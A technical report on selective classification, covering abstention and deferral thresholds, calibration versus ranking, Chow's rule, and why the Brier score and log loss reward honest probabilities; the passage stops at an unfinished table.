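# Proper scoring rules and selective prediction: training calibrated classifiers that can abstain or defer

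## What a classifier that can decline to answer must do

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models that can decline to answer. These models are usually classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, however weak the evidence, while a selective classifier returns one only when it is likely enough to be right. A selective classifier therefore needs a reliable estimate of the probability that it is right. Scoring rules, an older subject of study, are functions that grade such estimates against what actually happens. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, so a forecaster or a model in training gains nothing on average by exaggerating.

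Scoring rules of this kind came out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how a forecaster who knows the scoring system may start "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he expects. Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Meteorologists and machine-learning researchers now call this the Brier score.

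The option to decline came from machines that read printed characters, which poor printing and device noise can make illegible. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and sought, among other things, the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates.

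### From class probabilities to an outcome

Most neural-network classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, one for each class. Shown a photograph, a three-class network might output 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. It predicts cat, the class with the largest number, and its confidence, written c, is that number, 0.70. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence as the probability that the prediction is correct. The two descriptions agree only if the softmax output is a true probability. The softmax doesn't guarantee this, because it turns any list of raw scores, good or bad, into positive numbers that sum to 1.

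A selection rule then compares c with a threshold t. If c is at least t, the system returns the class; otherwise, it withholds the class. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this system as a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g is a selection function that equals 1 for "answer" and 0 for "don't know". The two parts can be built separately. Geifman and El-Yaniv added a g to already trained networks without changing f.

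Under fairly general conditions, the best rule for abstaining is a single threshold on the expected loss of answering. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved this for a designer who assigns a loss to abstaining, one who caps the error rate, and one who sets a minimum share of cases to answer. Cases exactly on the threshold may require a random choice. If all errors count equally, the expected loss is the probability of error. The result assumes that the rule uses the true probability of error, or at least a score that ranks cases in the same order, but a trained network supplies only an estimate.

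The system around the model determines what happens to a case below the threshold. A classifier abstains when it gives no answer, and defers when it passes the case to a named expert, human or machine, whose own error rate and cost count in the result. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation, where an algorithm removes posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. They also suggest triage of chest X-rays, with a model reading some of the films and a radiologist the others.

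In their formulation, each case incurs the classifier's cost if it answers and the expert's cost if it defers. If the expert's cost is replaced with a constant, the problem becomes abstention, where every unanswered case has the same cost. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) draws the same connection. Historically, abstention came first, and deferral developed from it. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces learning to defer back to Chow and dates the first learning-to-defer framework, which included the human expert's decision in the cost, to 2018.

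A constant cost doesn't account for an expert who may be strong on some inputs and weak on others, and who may have information that the model lacks. Mozannar and Sontag mention side-information that is kept from the model because of privacy concerns. Low model confidence is therefore not enough reason to defer a case, since deferring makes things worse if the expert is even less likely to get it right.

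Older papers use "rejecting an input" for what this report calls abstaining, and "reject option" for the option to do so. Papers on deferral often use "rejector" for the function that sends cases to the expert.

### Ten cases

The arithmetic from here on uses the following example. A classifier has labelled ten test inputs. The table lists them in order of confidence, marks each prediction as correct (1) or wrong (0), and applies a confidence threshold of 0.80.

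| Case | Confidence c | Correct? | Outcome at t = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | answer |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | answer |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1 | answer |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0 | answer |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1 | answer |
| 6 | 0.76 | 1 | abstain |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 | abstain |
| 8 | 0.64 | 1 | abstain |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0 | abstain |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0 | abstain |

If the model answers everything, it gets six of ten right, an accuracy of 0.60. Two quantities describe what the threshold does to it:

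- Coverage is the share of cases the model answers.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the model answers: wrong answers divided by answers given.

At t = 0.80 the model answers cases 1 to 5, so coverage is 5/10 = 0.5. It gets only case 4 wrong, so selective risk is 1/5 = 0.2, half the error rate of 0.4 without abstention. To achieve this, the model left half the cases unanswered, including two (cases 6 and 8) that it would have got right. Selective risk does not count these missed correct answers, so it means little unless coverage is reported with it. It is undefined for a model that never answers, because the denominator is zero.

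When a classifier defers, the total number of errors also depends on the expert. Suppose the five cases below the threshold go to an expert who gets four of them right. The model and expert together then make two errors in ten cases, compared with four for the model alone, and every case has an answer. If the expert got only one of the five right, the total would be five errors, one more than the model makes alone.

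Ten cases are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to estimate the selective risk reliably, since one more error among the five answers would double it from 0.2 to 0.4. Real evaluations use far more data. Geifman and El-Yaniv, for example, trained a network to about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they chose a threshold to keep the error rate under 1%, the network answered about 79% of roughly 5,000 test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

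### Calibration and ranking

A confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence, or in symbols

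P(answer correct | c = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

The classifier in the table is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.775 and an accuracy of 0.60. It is overconfident on both sides of the 0.80 threshold. The five cases above the threshold have a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the five below have a mean confidence of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.40. Such overconfidence is fairly common in practice. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 was well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

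Comparing two averages is only a rough check. A model that is overconfident on half its cases and underconfident on the other half can have a mean confidence equal to its accuracy and still be badly calibrated. Checking the exact definition on a finite sample is also impossible, because confidence varies continuously and few cases share a value (none in the table do). Measures of calibration therefore group cases of similar confidence, as the comparison above and below 0.80 did.

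The other respect is ranking, which is how well confidence places correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. One way to measure this is to pair every correct case with every wrong one. The table's six correct and four wrong cases make 24 pairs, and the correct case has the higher confidence in 20 of them. In the other four pairs, correct cases 5, 6 and 8 rank below case 4, which is wrong, and case 8 also ranks below case 7, which is wrong too. With a perfect ranking, all six correct cases would come first, and the model could answer 60% of the inputs without error.

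At a given coverage, the ranking of the scores alone determines which cases the model answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax outputs for selection despite doubts about reading them as probabilities, arguing that selection needs a coherent ranking and does not depend on the absolute values. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) state this more formally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same cases accepted at each coverage, so accuracy on those cases does not change, however much calibration improves.

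Squaring every confidence in the table illustrates this. For example, 0.98 becomes 0.96, 0.82 becomes 0.67 and 0.52 becomes 0.27. (Squaring has no special merit, but it keeps the order and happens to suit these numbers. A top choice can have a confidence of 0.27 if there are four or more classes.) Mean confidence falls to 0.62, close to the accuracy of 0.60. The five most confident cases now average 0.83 against an accuracy of 0.80, and the other five average 0.42 against 0.40. On this crude check, the overconfidence has nearly gone. But the five most confident cases are the same as before, with the same one error, so the selective risk at a coverage of 0.5 is still 0.2.

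Calibration matters for abstaining when the threshold is meant as a probability. If the threshold stays at 0.80 after the squaring, only cases 1 to 3 clear it, and the model answers three inputs instead of five. Someone who picks a threshold by trying several on labelled data can ignore this, since the search will find the right cut-off on any scale. But if the threshold is 0.80 because an answer is worth giving only when it has at least an 80% chance of being correct, the confidences must be calibrated. The original confidences ran well above the model's accuracy, so although case 5 cleared the threshold at 0.82, that figure could not be trusted as its chance of being correct.

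Calibration without ranking is even less useful. Suppose a model makes the same ten predictions but always gives 0.60 as its confidence. It is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on these cases, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because any threshold accepts all ten or none. Brier made the equivalent point about weather forecasts. Their usefulness depends not only on how well forecast frequencies match observed ones, but also on how often the forecaster departs from middling probabilities, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

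### Where language models fit

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a short list, so it has no ready-made probability for each possible answer. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the model assigns each string its own probability, and neither is the probability that the answer is right. The classification framework still applies if the classes are "correct" and "incorrect" for the answer the model has given. Confidence is then the probability that this answer is correct, which may be very low, as when the model's best guess at an obscure date has a one in twenty chance of being right.

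A language model may write out a confidence score as part of its response, or a designer may compute the score from the probabilities of the words or train a second model to predict it. The rest of the method then applies to language models too, so the ten rows of the table could be ten questions put to a chatbot. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses the same set-up as the work on image classifiers, with a predictor, a threshold on a confidence score, coverage and selective risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses this set-up for scientific reasoning, and reports the error rate when the model answers 80% and 90% of cases.

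Selective prediction is harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Someone has to judge whether each free-text answer is correct, and a partly correct answer does not fit a binary label. A language model can also abstain by writing that it does not know, without a separate rule that compares a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage and selective risk can still be measured in that case, because they require only a record of which questions the model answered and which answers were correct. Calibration and ranking can be measured only if the model also supplies a confidence.

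## When an answer is worth the risk of error

The ten-case table used a confidence threshold of 0.80 without explanation. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses λ points. The designer chooses the error penalty λ to reflect the harm an error does.

### From an error penalty to a threshold

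Let q be the true probability that the model's answer to a given input is correct. Answering earns 1 with probability q and loses λ with probability 1 − q, so the expected gain is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns exactly 0. Answering is therefore better when (1 + λ)q − λ is above 0, which rearranges to

q > t, where t = λ/(1 + λ).

When q equals t, answering and abstaining are equally good. With several classes, the model should consider only the most probable one, since every other class has a lower q, and abstain if that q is below t. This is known as Chow's rule, and it is still the benchmark for newer methods. For example, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) builds rejectors in a different way and proves that they can match Chow's rule at any penalty for abstaining.

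The table gives the threshold for four penalties, along with the expected gain from an answer that has a 90% chance of being correct.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected gain of answering at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −9 |

The threshold of 0.80 in the ten-case example corresponds to an error penalty of 4. An answer that is 90% likely to be correct is well worth giving at that penalty, but at a penalty of 99 it loses nine points on average.

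Papers in Chow's tradition usually count losses instead of points. A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a fixed loss in between, called the reject cost. Franc and colleagues state the rule that the classifier abstains when the expected loss of answering exceeds the reject cost. Counting losses is equivalent to counting points. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining gives up 1 point and an error gives up 1 + λ, so the reject cost is 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 4 the reject cost is 0.2, and the model answers when its probability of error is below 0.2.

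The expected gain from answering equals (1 + λ)(q − t), and its size is the average loss from a wrong decision about whether to answer. At λ = 4, answering a case with q = 0.78, which is 0.02 below the threshold, loses only 0.1 points on average. At λ = 99, answering at q = 0.97, also 0.02 below the threshold, loses 2 points. High penalties therefore require much more accurate probabilities close to 1, where a designer has few errors to learn from.

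With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5. If the penalty for an error is below 1, the threshold is below 0.5, so the model never abstains. A designer who wants a two-class model to abstain has to penalize an error more than they reward a correct answer.

The designer also chooses the score of zero for abstaining. If the unanswered cases go to an expert, the designer has to replace that zero with the expert's expected score, which depends on the probability that the expert is right. An exam for language models can also include the value of λ in its instructions, so that the model can calculate when a guess is worthwhile.

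### When the two kinds of error differ

A single penalty doesn't suit a medical test, where missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, worked through this problem with a public dataset of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. Tortorella tried seven sets of payoffs. One of them was as follows, in arbitrary units:

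| Decision | Patient has diabetes | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Label "diabetes" | +50 | −100 |
| Label "healthy" | −200 | +25 |
| Abstain and test again | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The same reasoning now gives two thresholds. Let p be the probability that the patient has diabetes. The label "diabetes" has an expected value of 50p − 100(1 − p), or 150p − 100, which beats −12.5 when p is above 0.58. The label "healthy" has an expected value of 25(1 − p) − 200p, or 25 − 225p, which beats −12.5 when p is below 0.17. When p is between 0.17 and 0.58, the best decision is to test again.

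A patient with a 60% chance of diabetes therefore gets the label "diabetes", while one with a 20% chance gets no label, even though "healthy" would be correct 80% of the time. No single confidence threshold can produce both decisions. The designer has to compare the expected loss of the best available label with the loss from abstaining, and confidence alone is enough only if all errors have the same loss.

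Tortorella chose the thresholds from the neural network's ROC curve, without assuming that the network's outputs were true probabilities. The curve plots the share of sick patients the network detects against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. For these payoffs, the method abstained when the network's score was between 0.10 and 0.70. It left 49% of each group of test patients unlabelled, and the average payoff rose from −7.2 without abstention to −4.0. The test set held less than a fifth of the 768 patients, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

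Abstaining never helped when Tortorella cut the two error costs to a quarter of their original values, to −50 and −25. "Diabetes" is then a better choice than a second test whenever p is above 0.17, and "healthy" is better whenever p is below 0.5, so one of the labels is always better than testing again. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, gives a general condition for two classes. If correct answers cost nothing, the two errors cost a and b, and abstaining costs the same whatever the true class, then abstaining can help only if it costs no more than ab/(a + b). For example, if a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 4, the limit is 0.8.

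### Three ways to state the goal

All of this requires a numerical penalty for abstaining, which is often hard to set. Franc and colleagues point out that the losses from errors and abstentions may be measured in different physical units. A hospital may know how much a repeat test costs but have no agreed way to weigh that against a missed diagnosis. Pietraszek found in simulations that the penalty chosen for abstaining had a large effect on how many cases went unclassified, so a rough guess can produce a very different system from the one the designer wanted.

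Pietraszek therefore proposed two other goals for two-class problems, and Franc and colleagues generalised them to any number of classes. That makes three ways to state what the system should do:

- *A cost for abstaining.* The designer sets the cost of an error and of an abstention, and the system minimises the expected total. This is the goal behind Chow's rule.
- *The lowest risk at a required coverage.* The designer sets the share of cases the system must answer, and the system makes selective risk as low as possible.
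- *The highest coverage at a permitted risk.* The designer sets the highest acceptable selective risk, and the system answers as many cases as it can within it.

Franc and colleagues proved that all three goals lead to the same form of rule. The classifier answers when the expected loss is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and chooses at random when it is exactly on the cut-off. Only the cut-off and the odds of the random choice depend on the goal. The result also holds for an already trained classifier that is not optimal, as long as selection uses that classifier's true expected losses.

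When coverage is fixed, a cut-off on the chance of error gives the lowest risk. Suppose a system answers a case with a 20% chance of error and abstains on one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the risk without changing coverage. If the goal is instead to answer as many cases as possible within a permitted risk, the same swap lowers the risk and leaves room to answer more cases. Under either goal, swaps stop helping only when no answered case has a higher chance of error than an unanswered one.

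A small example shows where the random choice comes in. Half of a model's cases are easy, with an error probability of 0.02, and half are hard, with an error probability of 0.10. The permitted selective risk is 0.05. If the model answers only the easy half, its risk is 0.02, well within the limit, but its coverage is only 0.5. If it answers everything, its risk is 0.06, which is too high. A cut-off that treats all hard cases alike has no other options. But if the model answers a random 60% of the hard cases, coverage rises to 0.8, and the risk is

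(0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.05.

The same mixture is the best strategy for someone who requires a coverage of 0.8. When abstaining carries a penalty instead, randomising is never necessary, because answering and abstaining are equally good for a case exactly on the cut-off. Pietraszek had already given a counterexample in which the best two-class system under a bounded goal lies between the available thresholds, and a weighted random choice between two classifiers can reach it. Randomising matters when many cases share a score, as they would if a model rounded its confidence to the nearest 10%. When scores vary continuously, almost no case falls exactly on the cut-off, so a plain threshold is enough.

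In this example the model answers hard cases with an error probability of 0.10, twice the permitted risk. This is allowed because the limit applies to the average over all answers, and the easy cases bring that average down. Limiting every answer to a 5% chance of error would require a cut-off of 0.05 on each case, which would reduce coverage to 0.5.

Setting a value for one goal also implies values for the others. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the size of the slope of the curve of error rate against rejection rate equals the rejection threshold. The error rate here is the share of all cases, including unanswered ones, that the model answers wrongly. In the example, each hard case the model declines removes 0.10 errors on average, and each easy case it declines after that removes only 0.02. Choosing a coverage of 0.8 therefore implies that an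 abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, which corresponds to λ = 9. Calculating this implied ratio is a useful check on a coverage target, because the ratio may be absurd. A proof by Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, links the cost and permitted-risk goals through an explicit relation between the reject cost and the target risk.

A cost for abstaining suits a user who knows what errors and abstentions cost, such as a company that pays a fixed fee for each manual review. A required coverage suits a team with limited expert time. Pietraszek describes a steady flow of cases to a human who can process only some of them. If 100 cases arrive each hour and the expert can handle 30, the model has to answer at least 70% of them. A permitted risk suits a user with an error target, as in Pietraszek's example of a medical test whose misclassification cost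 must be reduced to a set value with as few abstentions as possible. If the threshold is chosen from a limited sample, the user also needs a statistical guarantee that the target will be met on future cases.

The choice matters most when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the share of hard cases in the example rises from 50% to 80%, and the designer resets the cut-off to meet the system's target. A system that has to keep its coverage at 0.8 then has a selective risk of 0.08. One that has to keep its risk at 0.05 can answer only 32% of cases, and the rest go to whoever handles the abstentions. With a fixed cost, the cut-off stays the same, and both coverage and risk may change.

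The three goals are equivalent when each prediction has its own loss. Credit scoring often uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC depends on pairs of cases, so no case has a loss of its own. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) derive a classifier for AUC that abstains on a band of scores, whose edges depend on the AUC and the proportion of positive cases. In their experiments, this classifier improved the AUC at a given coverage more than methods designed for accuracy did.

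### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

Chow's rule compares t with q, the true probability of being correct, but a working system has only its confidence c. Tortorella objected that the rule can rarely be applied unchanged because it relies on exact probabilities. In the ten-case table, for example, λ = 4 gives a threshold of 0.80, so the model answers cases 1 to 5. Four are correct and one is wrong, so the score is 4 − 4 = 0, the same as if the model had never answered. A threshold of 0.90 would admit only cases 1 to 3, all correct, and score 3.

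If the confidences had been accurate, the first five cases would have earned 2.75 points on average, which is the sum of 5c − 4 over the five. The formula for t is correct, but the model is overconfident. (A single case decides this comparison. Had case 4 been correct, the cut at 0.80 would have scored 5 and beaten the cut at 0.90.)

One response is to keep the confidences and move the cut-off to wherever it scores best on labelled data, but the designer has to search again whenever the penalty changes. At λ = 1, for example, the cut-off of 0.90 still scores 3, but 0.75 would score 4. The other response is to correct the confidences and keep the formula. With the squared confidences from the earlier calculation, the formula's cut-offs score 3 at λ = 4 and 4 at λ = 1, the highest scores any cut-off can reach on these ten cases. At λ = 9, though, the squared confidences score 2 and the original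 ones score 3, so a rough correction doesn't help at every penalty.

Miscalibration may also differ between classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a model is overconfident only when it predicts "forest", for instance, a higher threshold for "forest" can compensate without making the model abstain more often on "water".

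For a single fixed penalty, the rule does not require full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that with a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no difference whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Only mistakes that put a case on the wrong side of the cut-off change the decision. A classifier can therefore learn to abstain without estimating probabilities. The drawback, which Franc and colleagues note for several such methods, is that changing the reject cost requires retraining. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, users with different penalties can each apply their own t to the same outputs.

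A model needs to rank cases well in addition to being calibrated. At λ = 4, the model that gives all ten cases a confidence of 0.60 is right to abstain on all of them, since answering them would score 6 − 16 = −10. But a model that can tell cases 1 to 3 from the rest would score 3 points by answering only those.

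## Why log loss and the Brier score reward honest probabilities

The formula for the abstention threshold works only if a model's confidence c matches q, the true probability that its answer is correct. The designer can't observe q, only whether each answer was right or wrong, and so has to reward accurate confidences with a score computed from c and that outcome. Over many cases with the same q, the average score should be best when c equals q.

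Write L(c, y) for the loss from stating c when the outcome is y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected loss is

q·L(c, 1) + (1 − q)·L(c, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, c = q minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if no other value of c does. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the same definitions with the sign reversed, so that a higher score is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), John McCarthy was the first to state the property clearly, in 1956.

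The term "honest" comes from the study of human forecasters, who may report probabilities they don't believe. A neural network has no private belief that could differ from its output, so for a network, strict properness means that moving its outputs away from the true probabilities raises its expected loss.

### Proofs for a right-or-wrong outcome

The Brier score is (y − c)², so its expected value is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c². Differentiating with respect to c gives

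−2q(1 − c) + 2(1 − q)c = 2(c − q).

This is negative when c is below q and positive when c is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until c reaches q and rises afterwards, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Multiplying out the expected loss also shows how much a misstatement costs:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

The first term is the loss that remains when c equals q, because the outcome is uncertain. The second is the extra loss from stating c instead of q.

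Log loss is −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its expected value is −q ln c − (1 − q) ln(1 − c), and the derivative is

−q/c + (1 − q)/(1 − c) = (c − q) / (c(1 − c)).

The denominator is positive for any c between 0 and 1, so the derivative again changes sign only at c = q. Log loss is strictly proper too. The extra loss from stating c is

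q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The table gives expected losses for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct. The last two columns are for absolute error, |y − c|, and the error rate of a rule that predicts "correct" whenever c is above 0.5.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error | Error rate |
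|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Overstating confidence can still improve the Brier score on a single answer, but it worsens the average. If a classifier that is right 70% of the time reports a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.7, its score improves from 0.09 to 0.01 on each correct answer but worsens from 0.49 to 0.81 on each wrong one. Its average score rises from 0.21 to 0.25, and lower is better.

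### Scores that reward something else

Absolute error looks like a reasonable alternative to the Brier score, since it also grows as the stated probability moves away from the outcome. Its expected value, however, is

q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c = q + (1 − 2q)c,

a straight line in c. If q is above 0.5, the line slopes downwards all the way to c = 1, so the best statement is complete certainty. For the 70% answer, the expected absolute error falls from 0.42 when c is honest to 0.30 when c is 1. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows that the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median of an outcome that is 1 in 70% of cases is simply 1. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about the linear score, a reward equal to the probability assigned to what happened. For a right-or-wrong outcome, that reward is 1 minus the absolute error.

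Lindgren describes a less obvious form of the same mistake, an early attempt to improve squared error by adding the variance of the forecast to penalize vague forecasts. With a 0-or-1 outcome, the variance is c(1 − c). Adding it to the Brier score, which is strictly proper, gives (y − c)² + c(1 − c), which simplifies to the absolute error |y − c|.

Accuracy fails differently because it gives the honest probability no advantage over other values above 0.5, which all have the same error rate in the table. Gneiting and Raftery classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. Selecting models by accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor a model that outputs an honest 0.7 over one that outputs 0.99.

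Lindgren proves that averaging a proper score over many cases leaves it proper, even if each case has a different true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which forecast is best. Dividing a proper score by a benchmark computed from the same outcomes, however, can make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, the gain from misstating probabilities shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows.

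### More than two classes

A classifier with K classes states a probability for each of them. Call the stated probabilities p₁ to p_K and the true ones q₁ to q_K. The multiclass Brier score adds up the squared differences between each stated probability and the outcome for that class, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Each class is a yes-or-no outcome, so the earlier identity applies to each in turn, and the extra loss from misstatement is the squared distance

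(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p_K − q_K)².

Multiclass log loss is −ln of the probability given to the true class. Its extra loss is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now the sum of q_k ln(q_k/p_k) over all classes. The divergence can't be negative because ln x is never more than x − 1. Its negative, the sum of q_k ln(p_k/q_k), is therefore at most the sum of p_k − q_k, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when p_k = q_k for every class.

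If the animal is a cat, the network that gave a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox has a Brier score of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 and a log loss of 0.357. With two classes, this sum over classes is twice the single-outcome Brier score, a difference that Lindgren attributes to tradition. The same forecasts can therefore have a Brier score of 0.10 in one paper and 0.20 in another, which matters when comparing published figures.

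A designer can score all the class probabilities, which rewards honest probabilities for every class, or score only the confidence in the top class against whether that answer was correct. Scoring only the top class doesn't reward the model for dividing the remaining probability honestly among the other classes, but it also works for a language model that states one number beside a free-text answer. The ten-case table uses this second method.

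### The convex curve behind every proper score

There are infinitely many other proper scores, and the same kind of graph describes them all. If we negate the loss to get a reward and plot the expected reward against the true probability q that the answer is correct, each stated probability c gives a straight line. The line's height is the reward for a wrong answer at q = 0 and the reward for a correct answer at q = 1.

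The curve G(q) shows the expected reward of an honest forecaster, whose statement changes with q. The line for c meets this curve at q = c, where c is the honest statement. If the score is proper, the line can't rise above the curve anywhere else, because a dishonest statement would then beat the honest one. Every such line is therefore a tangent to the curve. A curve that lies on or above all its tangents is convex, meaning it bends upwards like a bowl.

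The argument also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and draw its tangent at c. The heights of the tangent at the two ends give a proper score:

reward if correct = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c),
reward if wrong = G(c) − cG′(c),

where G′(c) is the slope of the curve at c. For the Brier score the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q), with slope 2q − 1, and the two formulas give −(1 − c)² and −c², as they should. The tangent at c = 0.9 has height −0.25 above q = 0.7, where the curve has height −0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the cost of saying 0.9 when the truth is 0.7.

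If the curve has a straight stretch, all statements along it share one tangent and earn the same rewards, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. For accuracy, the curve is a V with its point at 0.5, so there are only two lines, one for each side. For absolute error, the lines are not tangent to the curve. At c = 0.7, the honest curve has a slope of 0.8 but the line for that statement has a slope of 0.4, so the line cuts through the curve.

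With more classes, the curve becomes a bowl-shaped surface over all possible sets of probabilities, and tangent planes replace the lines. McCarthy found this characterisation for finite sets of outcomes, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version and extended it to outcomes of any kind, including continuous ones such as temperature.

### A proper score as an average over abstention thresholds

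Proper scores have a closer connection with abstention. Start with the earlier payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for an error and 0 for abstaining, and multiply them all by 1 − t, where t = λ/(1 + λ) is the threshold. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, an error loses t, and abstaining still earns 0. This rescaling doesn't change the best decision. The expected gain from answering becomes

q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t.

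Suppose that many users read the same confidence c, each with a different threshold, and that each accepts the answer when c exceeds their own t. Compare their results with those of someone who already knows the outcome. If the answer is correct, that person would accept it at every threshold, so users with thresholds above c each miss out on 1 − t. If the answer is wrong, that person would never accept it, so users with thresholds below c each lose t. Give threshold t a weight w(t) to reflect how much it matters, and add up the shortfalls:

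L(c, 1) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from c to 1,
L(c, 0) = ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to c.

With equal weights, w(t) = 1, the two integrals are (1 − c)²/2 and c²/2, each half the corresponding Brier score. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), we get log loss, because the first integral becomes ∫ dt/t from c to 1, or −ln c, and the second becomes ∫ dt/(1 − t) from 0 to c, or −ln(1 − c).

Averaging the payoffs themselves, with equal weights, gives y/2 − (y − c)²/2, which is half the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus y/2. The stated confidence can't change the y/2 term, but the term does matter if the model also chooses the answer, and some rewards for language models include a similar one. For log loss, the weights grow so fast near t = 0 that the average payoff of a correct answer is infinite, but the shortfall remains finite.

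This derivation explains why honest probabilities score best. When c = q, every user makes the best decision for their own threshold. When c differs from q, only users with thresholds between the two decide wrongly. If q is 0.7 and c is 0.9, a user with t = 0.8 accepts an answer worth q − t = −0.1. Users with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95 lose nothing, because they would have made the same choice if c were 0.7. With equal weight on every threshold, the losses between 0.7 and 0.9 add up to 0.02, half of the 0.04 in the Brier calculation.

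Mark Schervish published the general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). In Gneiting and Raftery's restatement, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome that meets mild continuity conditions has this form for some choice of weights, and it is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds has some weight. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe the same structure as a mixture of misclassification losses, each with its own relative penalties for the two kinds of error. The weight at t is also the convex curve's curvature at t. A straight stretch of the curve therefore corresponds to a range of thresholds with no weight, and misstating a probability within that range is not penalized.

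### Choosing between the two

Each proper score averages over thresholds, so choosing a score means deciding which thresholds matter most. The table shows how much weight the Brier score and log loss put on four ranges of thresholds. The weights can be compared only within a column, because multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks forecasts.

| Threshold t | Error penalty λ | Weight, equal (Brier) | Weight, log loss |
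|---|---|---|---|
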